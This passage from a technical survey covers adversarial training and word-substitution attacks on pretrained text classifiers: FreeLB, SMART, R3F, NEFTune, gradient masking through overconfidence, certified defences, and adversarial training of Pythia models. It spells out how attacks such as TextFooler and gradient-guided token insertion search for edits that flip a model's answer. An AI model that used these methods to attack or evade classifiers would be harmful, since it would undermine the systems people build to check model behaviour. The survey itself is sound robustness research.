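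It is less clear how much longer an adversarial step takes. Liu and colleagues say "approximately 1.5 times longer", but their time-matched control implies that it takes about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary step. They count three forward and two backward passes, instead of one of each, which also suggests a factor of about 2.3.

RoBERTa's original pretraining used so much text that another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining did not improve its accuracy on MNLI or SST-2. The same number of steps with ALUM raised RoBERTa-large from 90.2% to 90.9% on MNLI. Also using adversarial training in fine-tuning added a little more, such as 0.4 points on the test set of SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset.

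### How much the GLUE gains amount to

The table compares published development-set scores for RoBERTa-large. The FreeLB figures are medians of five runs. The ALUM figures are averages of five runs and use adversarial pretraining but plain fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues give one figure per task for SMART, with no measure of spread.

| Task | Training examples | Plain | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
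| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.9 |

FreeLB and SMART gained most on RTE and CoLA, the tasks with the fewest examples, as expected of regularisers. On the other tasks, no method gained a full point.

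SMART's 92.0% on RTE stands out, but the test results do not clearly confirm it. A single SMART model scored 87.9% on the test set, slightly below the 88.2% of a RoBERTa ensemble fine-tuned without adversarial training. RoBERTa had the advantage of ensembling, so the comparison doesn't refute the gain either.

The MRPC results for SMART are also doubtful. Jiang and colleagues compare its F1 score of 92.1 with a published 90.9 for plain RoBERTa. But Zhu and colleagues label the same 90.9 as accuracy, and their own runs of plain RoBERTa had a median accuracy of 90.69%. SMART's accuracy was 89.2%, so it may have made the model worse on this task.

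Better plain fine-tuning closes part of the gap. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and corrected a known bias in the optimiser, without perturbation. Their best score in ten runs on SST-2 was 96.9%, the same as SMART's and slightly above FreeLB's. On CoLA it was 69.4, a gain less than half the size of FreeLB's.

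### Random noise with a consistency penalty

Aghajanyan and colleagues then dropped the adversarial search altogether. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's symmetric divergence but measures it at a random point:

J(x) + λ S(p(·|x), p(·|x + z))

Each value in z is random noise on a scale of 10⁻⁵, drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. A variant called R4F also limits how sharply the output layer can respond to its input.

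R3F does not search for an adversarial perturbation, so it needs only one more forward pass than plain fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues count the equivalent of four forward passes per step for R3F, three for plain fine-tuning and at least six for FreeLB or SMART.

With RoBERTa-large, R3F roughly matched the adversarial methods. Its best CoLA score in ten runs was 71.2, against published scores of 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. Its median on MNLI was 91.10%, compared with 90.85% for SMART and 90.8% for the improved plain fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues write that R3F and R4F "unanimously improve" on plain fine-tuning, but on SST-2 they report lower medians for R4F (96.8%) and R3F (96.2%) than for improved plain fine-tuning (96.9%). SMART's median was 96.6%.

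They attribute the gains to less "representational collapse", their term for the loss of general information from pretraining when a model is fine-tuned on one task. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. On every task, R3F or R4F gave the best result and plain fine-tuning the worst. This supports the idea that the penalty preserves information, but does not identify which part of the penalty does so.

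### Why random noise no longer did worse

Differences between the two comparisons probably explain why these results appear to contradict the 2016 controls on film reviews, where random noise gave only about two-fifths of VAT's gain.

The most important difference is how far the perturbation moves the class scores. With 25,600 embedding values, a worst-case change of 10⁻⁵ per value would typically move a score over 100 times as far as random noise of the same size, if the score depends on many of the values to a similar degree. The consistency penalty grows with the square of that movement, so it would be over 10,000 times as large for SMART as for R3F. The two methods used similar values of λ, so if the perturbation were responsible for the gains, R3F should have produced almost none.

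A recent experiment suggests that perturbations of this size have little effect. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, trained BERT-base on 1,000 customer questions from Banking77, a banking dataset with 77 classes. They used one-step adversarial training on the true labels. Accuracy was 66.4% without a perturbation, 67.4% with an ε of 10⁻⁵ and 72.9% with an ε of 10⁻⁴. The one-point gain at 10⁻⁵ is within the variation between runs. They trained only a small set of added weights, so the result may not apply exactly to full fine-tuning.

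Dropout is a more plausible source of R3F's gains. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 and do not mention keeping the same units off in the clean and noisy passes. If different units were off, the two outputs would have differed even without noise, and the penalty would mainly have trained the network to give consistent answers under dropout. *R-Drop* (2021) proposes this as a regulariser, running the same unperturbed input through the network twice and penalising the divergence between the outputs. The same effect could explain part of SMART's gain. Neither the SMART paper nor the R3F paper includes the obvious control, a consistency penalty with the noise set to zero.

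The models and the losses differ too. The 2016 LSTM was also trained on unlabelled reviews from its own task, which VAT used to move the decision boundary. R3F used only labelled examples and a much better pretrained transformer, whose representation fine-tuning could damage. Almost any mild constraint on fine-tuning may limit that damage, which would also explain why SMART's limit on updates worked nearly as well on RTE as its VAT penalty.

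Finally, the methods can hardly be distinguished on the GLUE tasks. At an accuracy of 88% on 277 pairs, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, whereas the 2016 comparison used 25,000 test reviews. R3F's results therefore show that the adversarial search is often not worth the extra computation for perturbations this small, but they do not show that direction is unimportant for larger ones.

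### Larger models and small datasets

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) later also found random noise useful for large language models, adding it to the embeddings while training the models to follow instructions. It drew uniform noise and scaled it to a Euclidean norm of about 0.58α across the whole text, with α between 5 and 15. The scaling rule comes from FreeLB's random start. The method uses no consistency penalty and no extra pass.

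On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the win rate of LLaMA-2-7B rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. Accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks did not change, so this is evidence of better conversation rather than better classification. The answers also became almost three times as long, and judges tend to prefer long answers, but length explains only part of the gain. Asking an otherwise similar LLaMA-1 model for long, comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32% to 48%, while adding noise raised it to 62%.

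Jain and colleagues also compared random noise against FreeLB on LLaMA-1-7B, using ChatGPT as the judge. Training with random noise gave a win rate of 67.5%, compared with 63.5% for FreeLB and 62.3% for plain training, even though they had tuned FreeLB's settings.

NEFTune is still in use. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to a model that finds company names, dates and other entities in 1,693 financial sentences. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to selected layers instead. It reports that mathematics scores improved with well-chosen settings, but results fluctuated on two broader benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro.

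For classification, Cohen and colleagues achieved the clearest recent gains by combining adversarial training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves most of the pretrained weights fixed. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, Adapter trains small extra layers, and BitFit trains only the constants each layer adds. The table shows clean accuracy for BERT-base with and without the one-step attack.

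| Method | Share of training data | Banking77, plain | Banking77, adversarial | IMDB, plain | IMDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| LoRA | 5% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Adapter | 100% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Adapter | 5% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| BitFit | 100% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| BitFit | 5% | 44.3% | 48.2% | 82.5% | 83.6% |

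On Banking77, the gains are large with 5% of the data and almost disappear with the full dataset. On IMDB, they are around one point or less at every data size, perhaps because 5% of a large two-class dataset is still enough to learn from.

The gains also depend on a weak starting point. On 5% of Banking77, switching from plain LoRA to plain Adapter raises accuracy by 22 points, three times the gain from adding adversarial training to LoRA. When DeBERTa-v3, a stronger transformer, was trained on a small part of Banking77, adversarial training added 23.6 points to LoRA but only 1.3 to full fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that fewer trainable weights focus the adversarial signal. LoRA may also have had more room to improve.

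Accuracy depends heavily on ε. In the experiment with 1,000 Banking77 questions, it peaked at 72.9% with an ε of 10⁻⁴, but fell to 63.0% at 10⁻³ and 4.4% at 10⁻². The main results use the same 72.9%, the highest from this search, so they may slightly overstate accuracy.

Results on text generation were mixed. Cohen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with LoRA on 200 examples of each of two question-answering tasks. FreeLB raised the score from 68.1 to 76.6 on TweetQA but lowered it from 58.9 to 57.0 on SQuAD. SMART lowered both scores, while NEFTune raised both by about one point. Cohen and colleagues' own embedding perturbation was less effective on such tasks, so they replaced it with reworded and misspelt inputs written by GPT-5.2. Training on whichever version gave the highest loss raised the scores to 80.8 on TweetQA and 59.8 on SQuAD.

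Other current work perturbs the embeddings of large language models to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Fu and Wang (2026) treat robustness and ordinary usefulness as a trade-off in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

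## Word-substitution attacks on adversarially trained text classifiers

So far, training on perturbed embeddings has mostly improved clean accuracy. It might also protect against an attacker who replaces or misspells words, because it smooths the classifier's output around every word, and a replacement might fall inside the smoothed region. Tests with real edits have found some protection on some datasets and none on others, and several of the largest reported gains turned out to result from failures of the attack.

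### How the attacks search for edits

A word-substitution attack looks for replacements that keep the meaning of a text but change the classifier's answer. It can't try every combination. With 50 candidates for each word, a 20-word snippet has more than 10³⁴ versions. Most attacks are therefore greedy and settle one word at a time. TextFooler, a common choice in benchmarks, works roughly like this:

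1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls.
2. Take the word whose deletion mattered most and try its nearest neighbours in an embedding space that places synonyms close together.
3. Keep the replacement that lowers the probability most, provided the new text is still similar enough to the old one.
4. Go on to the next word, until the classifier changes its answer or no words are left.

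For the 20-word snippet, this takes about 1,000 queries to the classifier.

Other attacks differ mainly in the replacements they try. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to predict words that fit the context. DeepWordBug edits characters to make typos. PSO searches over whole combinations of replacements instead of choosing them greedily. All of these attacks use the classifier's probabilities to tell which edits are working.

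None of them guarantees that the meaning stays the same. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that a word's nearest neighbours are not always synonyms, and that attacks without a limit sometimes replace every word in a sentence. The similarity check in step 3 relies on another neural network, which can also be wrong. Some altered texts may no longer fit their original label, so published figures for accuracy under attack are probably somewhat too low.

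### Why synonyms can lie further apart than ε

In the 2016 film-review classifier, ε was already too small for a perturbation to move the embedding of "good" to that of "bad", and researchers who fine-tune transformers often use much smaller values. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.003. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, accept synonyms up to 0.5 away in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings. That distance is about 170 times larger, but the two embedding spaces have different scales, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

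An attacker can also replace several words. If ten replacements each move an embedding by 0.5, the combined vector for the text moves by 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6.

The problem is smaller than the distance between synonyms suggests, because a synonym rarely lies in the direction that increases the loss most. If the loss is close to linear, a synonym 0.5 away at 85° to the gradient raises the loss only as much as a worst-case perturbation of length 0.04. Training with an ε well below the distance between synonyms can therefore partly protect the classifier, but an ε of 0.003 would still be too small in this example.

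Raising ε until the ball around each word includes all its synonyms causes a different problem, because the ball also includes every other word within that distance. For "good", these may include "bad".

### DeBERTa on film-review snippets

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned the transformer DeBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets and attacked it in four ways. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: multi-step adversarial training on the embeddings, FreeLB, and augmentation. Augmentation adds adversarial texts to the training data, which they generated beforehand by running DeepWordBug against an ordinarily trained model. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three random seeds.

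| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Multi-step on embeddings | 88.24% | 33.65% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| FreeLB | 88.74% | 32.52% | 19.51% | 24.55% | 24.52% |
| Augmentation with typos | 87.12% | 34.74% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 37.43% |

Both embedding methods helped a little. Under TextFooler, the classifier got about 22 more of the 1,066 snippets right with multi-step training than with ordinary training, and about 18 more with FreeLB. FreeLB's gain of 1.7 percentage points is no larger than its standard deviation between seeds. The gains under PWWS and DeepWordBug were four to six points, but the classifier still got about three-quarters of the attacked snippets wrong.

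Augmentation helped most against DeepWordBug, the attack that had produced its training texts, adding 17 points there but only three to six under the other three attacks. Testing a defence only against the attack used to train it would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

Clean accuracy did not improve with any of the three methods, so on this dataset they did not work as regularisers either.

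### Overconfidence that hides adversarial examples

Raina and colleagues saw far larger gains from a method that combines the gradients of several adversarial examples for each text. They traced these gains to gradient normalisation, which rescales the weight gradient to length 1 before every update. When they added it to multi-step training, accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 19.92% to 58.02%. Adding it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, gave 47.22%.

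Normalisation had made the models overconfident. The ordinary model gave its chosen class an average probability of 97.08% on clean snippets, and the normalised one gave it 99.96%. A likely reason is that the gradient usually shrinks once the model classifies a batch correctly, but normalisation scales it back up to full length, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 1.

Overconfidence makes the attack's search fail. Suppose the correct class leads the other by a score of 2.0, and that deleting one word cuts the lead to 1.5 while deleting another cuts it to 1.0. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.82 or 0.73, so the attack starts with the second word. Multiplying all the scores by 20 raises the leads to 40, 30 and 20 without changing the classifier's answers. But all three probabilities are then within a hundred-millionth of 1, and single-precision arithmetic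 rounds them to exactly 1, which leaves the attack no basis for ranking the words.

This is a form of gradient masking. An attacker can undo it by dividing the scores by a number T (the temperature) before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 20 restores the original probabilities in the example. Raina and colleagues chose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled validation texts. They then ran each attack on the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original model.

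| Training | Mean confidence on clean snippets | TextFooler | TextFooler after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, scores scaled up afterwards | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| Multi-step | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| Multi-step, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

The second row is the most convincing because scaling up a trained model's scores cannot change any of its answers, yet it appeared to triple accuracy under attack. Rescaling removed the whole gain, both there and in multi-step training with normalised gradients. Without normalisation, rescaling made almost no difference, so overconfidence does not explain the small gains from ordinary multi-step training and FreeLB.

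Raina and colleagues also compared TextFooler's rankings of the words in each snippet before and after the scores were scaled up. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, although the order should hardly have changed with exact arithmetic.

Another warning sign, familiar from the work on handwritten digits, appeared in the overconfident model that had first shown the effect. Under TextFooler, its accuracy fell to 52.47% on adversarial texts made for the ordinary model, compared with 56.54% on texts made for the overconfident model itself. Texts made for the ordinary model also lowered its accuracy more under PWWS and DeepWordBug.

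To rescale the classifier's outputs, an attacker needs its scores, or probabilities with enough decimal places. If the attacker sees only rounded probabilities, the classifier's overconfidence may be a real obstacle, though a better search could still overcome it.

Underconfident models can cause the same problem. When every probability was close to 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Choosing the temperature T by validation loss barely helped, but searching for the temperature that made the attack most effective brought accuracy back down to 21.98%.

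The original method kept some of its protection after rescaling when training used more attack steps. Its corrected accuracy under PWWS was 31.21% with seven steps, compared with 23.08% with three, which was close to the 20.42% of ordinary training.

#### Voting ensembles

Li and colleagues had found a similar effect in defences that classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. SAFER, which replaces random words with synonyms, was 31.8% accurate under the TextFooler attack when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% accurate when it took a vote among their predicted labels. Its accuracy on unattacked text was 94.3% with either method.

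The copies usually agree, so the share of votes for the correct class stays near 100% until an edit changes many of their answers at once. A single replacement therefore produces no measurable progress, and the attack stops trying to replace that word. Li and colleagues recommended averaging the scores when testing such a defence, because good attacks on voting ensembles did not yet exist.

### Training at a high temperature

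Raina and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which they divided the scores by a large temperature T when computing the training loss and removed the division after training. With T set to 200, a gap of 200 between two class scores counts as a gap of 1, so the model has to separate the scores much more to lower its loss.

On Rotten Tomatoes, the high temperature raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. These figures are for ordinary training with normalised gradients, after correction for overconfidence. Adding multi-step perturbations to the high temperature gave 24.55% under TextFooler, no improvement over the temperature alone. However, the results at high temperature varied a good deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points.

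Raina and colleagues suggest that larger gaps between the class scores make it harder for an edit to change the prediction. That cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying every score by 20 also widens the gaps but doesn't protect any text. The gap has to grow relative to how much an edit reduces it. At a high training temperature, every training text continues to affect the weights almost equally, even after the model classifies it correctly. This may be how the relative gap grows for texts that would have little effect on the weights in ordinary training.

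The remedy did not work on every dataset. On a collection of tweets labelled with six emotions, a temperature of 20 left accuracy under TextFooler at about 6%. A temperature of 200 raised it to 11.82% but cut clean accuracy from 92.72% to 85.67%. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50% with the full training set. With only 10,000 training articles, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

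### Why other benchmarks found more protection, or less

Li and colleagues report much larger gains from perturbing embeddings. They tested BERT on AG News and IMDB, using the same limits for all attacks. An attack could try at most 50 candidates per word and replace at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review. They also set a minimum similarity to the original text and a maximum number of queries. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler.

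| Source | Model and data | Ordinary | Multi-step | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 17.8% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, emotion tweets | 5.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Raina and colleagues | DeBERTa, AG News | 31.6% | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, AG News | 19.1% | 24.8% | 31.6% |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | 10.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% |

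Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from their use of different datasets. On AG News, the only dataset they share, FreeLB added 12.5 points in both. Neither study explains why the same training helps so much more on news articles than on short review snippets or tweets.

The limit on perturbation size, ε, also affects robustness. Li and colleagues found that after multi-step adversarial training on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with an ε of 0.01, 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with 1. They then removed the limit from FreeLB and used 30 adversarial steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. This version, FreeLB++, had the highest accuracy under TextFooler in the benchmark, at 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB. Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB.

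Raina and colleagues set ε to 1, but their perturbations could reach at most 0.2, because they took five steps of 0.03 from a random start of 0.05. Some of the difference between their small gains and the results of FreeLB++ may therefore come from the number of steps.

The evidence for FreeLB++ also calls for caution. Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical ε for FreeLB, but its inventors used 0.6 on SST-2, so the ordinary FreeLB in the benchmark may be weaker than usual. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly below FreeLB's 43.9%. The benchmark also predates the temperature test, so masking may account for part of FreeLB++'s gain.

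On AG News, clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack kept rising until 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for multi-step training. Someone who tunes ε and the number of steps on clean validation data will therefore tend to choose too few steps for robustness.

#### Clean accuracy without protection

Altinisik and colleagues did roughly that. They fine-tuned BERT with three attack steps and an ε of 0.003, even smaller than the 0.01 that had barely helped on AG News. The last two columns show the attack success rate averaged over TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T, so lower is better. A2T uses the gradient to choose which words to replace.

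| Training | Clean, IMDB | Clean, Rotten Tomatoes | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 85.27% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Multi-step on embeddings | 93.80% | 86.59% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| VAT-style penalty on embeddings | 93.24% | 86.49% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| Word replacements from A2T | 92.59% | 83.58% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 84.96% | 41.6% | 56.5% |

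Multi-step training on the embeddings gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets but little or no protection against attacks. TextFooler was the only attack it made more successful. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% after ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues present the gain in clean accuracy as a new finding for language models, although Miyato and colleagues had reported such a gain in 2016.

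Training on real word replacements, by contrast, gave some protection but lowered clean accuracy. On IMDB, A2T took about 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because it searched for new replacements throughout training. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some replacements changed the meaning of a text, so the model learned from wrong labels.

Back-translation, which translates the training texts into another language and back, gave the best protection on IMDB with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even though it does not search for the model's weaknesses. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, which allows more varied rewordings.

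Embedding training clearly lowered the success rate of only one attack, A2T, from 33.8% to 20.9% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB. A2T uses the gradient of the loss to choose its words, so the training may have made the model more robust to this kind of edit, or it may only have made the gradient less useful for choosing them.

### Training over regions spanned by synonyms

Training can use a region that fits a word's synonyms better than a ball does. Two methods, ASCC and DNE, use the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings with no negative weights. For a word with two synonyms, the hull is a triangle with one word at each corner.

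The hull includes every listed synonym, however distant, without extending equally far in other directions. Sato and colleagues' regulariser similarly used perturbations towards real words, but it allowed negative weights and limited the size of the perturbations. Training then searches the hulls for the points that raise the loss most. Most of these points still match no word, although the hulls' corners are real replacements.

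The protection depends heavily on which synonyms the defender lists. Li and colleagues took the attacker's and defender's synonyms from different embedding spaces, then repeated the test with a shared list. The table gives results for BERT on AG News. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 94.5% on clean text and 19.1% under TextFooler.

| Method | Clean, separate lists | TextFooler, separate lists | Clean, shared list | TextFooler, shared list |
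|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 91.4% | 39.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 93.8% | 46.6% |

Knowing the attacker's synonym list added 11 to 16 points. The separate lists overlapped a good deal, so even a moderate mismatch between them removes much of the benefit. Real attackers do not publish their lists, and Li and colleagues argue that tests should assume separate ones.

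With separate lists, the hull methods did no better than FreeLB, which needs no list and reached 31.6%. On IMDB, ASCC lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.8%, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 19.4%, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB. Raina and colleagues found that ASCC had the highest accuracy under TextFooler of the standard methods on AG News, at 49.80%, but on Rotten Tomatoes its accuracy was 15.13%, below the 17.82% of ordinary training.

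### Guarantees for listed substitutions

All the figures so far come from particular attacks. Certified methods are instead designed to prove that no permitted edit can change the classifier's prediction. For text, the permitted edits are usually any combination of word replacements from a fixed list of synonyms.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) puts a box around each word and its listed synonyms. Suppose a word is represented by the numbers (1.0, 0.5) and its only synonym by (0.8, 0.3). The box contains every point with a first number between 0.8 and 1.0 and a second between 0.3 and 0.5. If a classifier's score is twice the first number minus the second, the score within the box ranges from 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 to 2 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. For a deep network, IBP passes lower and upper limits through each layer in turn. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit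 for every other class, no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer.

This one calculation covers an enormous number of texts. A 100-word review with eight synonyms for each word has about 10⁹⁵ versions.

The limits are also too loose. In the example, the two real words have scores of 1.5 and 1.3, but the box allows anything from 1.1 to 1.7. The slack accumulates over words and layers, so the method often fails to certify texts whose classification no listed substitution could change. Training for tight limits reduces the slack but makes the classifier less accurate. Bouri and Saoud report that IBP lowered the clean accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%. For an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics.

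The guarantee applies only to the listed synonyms. It does not cover other synonyms, typos, or inserted or deleted words. If the list contains a word that reverses the meaning, the method guarantees the wrong answer for that replacement.

IBP also has to propagate bounds through every layer, which makes it difficult to use with large pretrained models. Randomised smoothing avoids this because it needs only a model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. If a large enough majority of these predictions agree, statistics can show that a limited edit would not change the majority. SAFER is one such method, and RanMASK is another, which hides random words and so needs no list of synonyms. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, RanMASK raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 37.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%. These are empirical results with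 averaged scores, and they do not measure how many articles the method could certify.

#### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud propose a guarantee that needs less computation. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input j of a part of the network, a number M_ij that the derivative of i with respect to j never exceeds in size. If a substitution changes the inputs by δ, then output i cannot change by more than:

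Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of M. For the LSTM, a training pass through IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

The inequality is a guarantee, but for an LSTM, M covers only a single step, in which the network reads one word. Certifying a whole text would require combining the limits for all the steps and comparing the result with the classifier's lead for the correct class. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but this equals their measured accuracy under PSO. A proved rate would count only the reviews whose lead is larger than the greatest possible change.

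The measured results are strong, and clean accuracy hardly drops. The table gives results for the convolutional network, with accuracy under attack measured using PSO.

| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PSO | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1.4% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 58.5% |
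| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 67.3% |

With BERT on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report 92.1% clean accuracy and 90.6% under TextFooler, twice the 45.3% of FreeLB++. The 90.6% and 45.3% figures are not directly comparable, because the FreeLB++ figure matches the one in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which limits the attack, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings on 500 reviews.

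The model loses only 1.5 points to an attack that defeats most other defences, which is also a reason to check for masking. Bouri and Saoud attribute the result to low sensitivity, which makes it hard for attacks to find effective replacements. Attacks would have the same difficulty with an underconfident model whose probabilities barely move. Rescaling the temperature would help to separate the two explanations, but their main results do not include such a test.

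Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. They write T_ijk for the limit on the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k, and penalise these numbers in training too. Their guarantee is that output i changes by at most:

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

This certificate cannot be tighter, although the paper describes it that way. M already bounds the first derivatives everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second sum can only make it larger. Any benefit of the new penalty must therefore come from its effect on training. A second-order bound could be tighter if the first sum used the actual derivatives at the original text instead of their worst-case values over all inputs.

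On Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network's reported accuracy under PSO rises from 67.3% to 90.7%, and Bouri and colleagues again call the higher figure certified. It exceeds the clean accuracy of 63.3%, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same texts. The accuracy under attack counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

90.7% of 63.3% is about 57.4% of all texts. The 2025 paper appears to count all texts, and on that basis the second-order method is ten points worse than the growth bound matrix alone. The same correction lowers the convolutional network's 92.3% under PSO on IMDB to 73.3%, compared with 84.3% for the earlier method. The second-order method does worse in all twelve comparisons that Bouri and colleagues report, across two networks, two datasets and three attacks. It also loses much more clean accuracy with the convolutional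 network, about ten points on IMDB and nine on Yahoo! Answers.

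## Language-model classifiers trained on pools of clean and attacked text

Attacking a classifier with real text and training it on the results is more direct than perturbing embeddings or listing synonyms. Augmentation with typos does this once, with a fixed set of texts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) instead kept attacking the classifier as it learned. They tested language models of very different sizes to see how the compute needed for attack and defence changes as models grow.

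### Models, tasks and attacks

Pythia, the main model family, suits this question because its ten members were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that predicts a class, which gave classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. They also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family with less openly documented training, and adversarially trained its models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

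Each classifier first went through three passes of ordinary training on 20,000 examples of one task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy that Howe and colleagues recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models. Qwen2.5 was used for only the first four tasks.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million weights | 11.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
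| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

All the attacks only insert a short string of tokens, normally at the end of the text. The strongest attack uses gradients to choose the tokens, a weaker one uses only the classifier's outputs, and a third tries random tokens. The strings are mostly gibberish, so they seldom change the right answer. They cannot change it in PasswordMatch and WordLength, because the instructions are to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a random sample.

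They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

### What goes into each round

One round of adversarial training has three steps:

1. Attack 200 texts from the clean training set, using the classifier in its current state, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training set.
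3. Train on these examples and save a copy of the classifier.

The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked texts rises by 200 each round until the fourth, and every round from then on uses 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. The mixed objective for handwritten digits gave clean and attacked examples equal weight.

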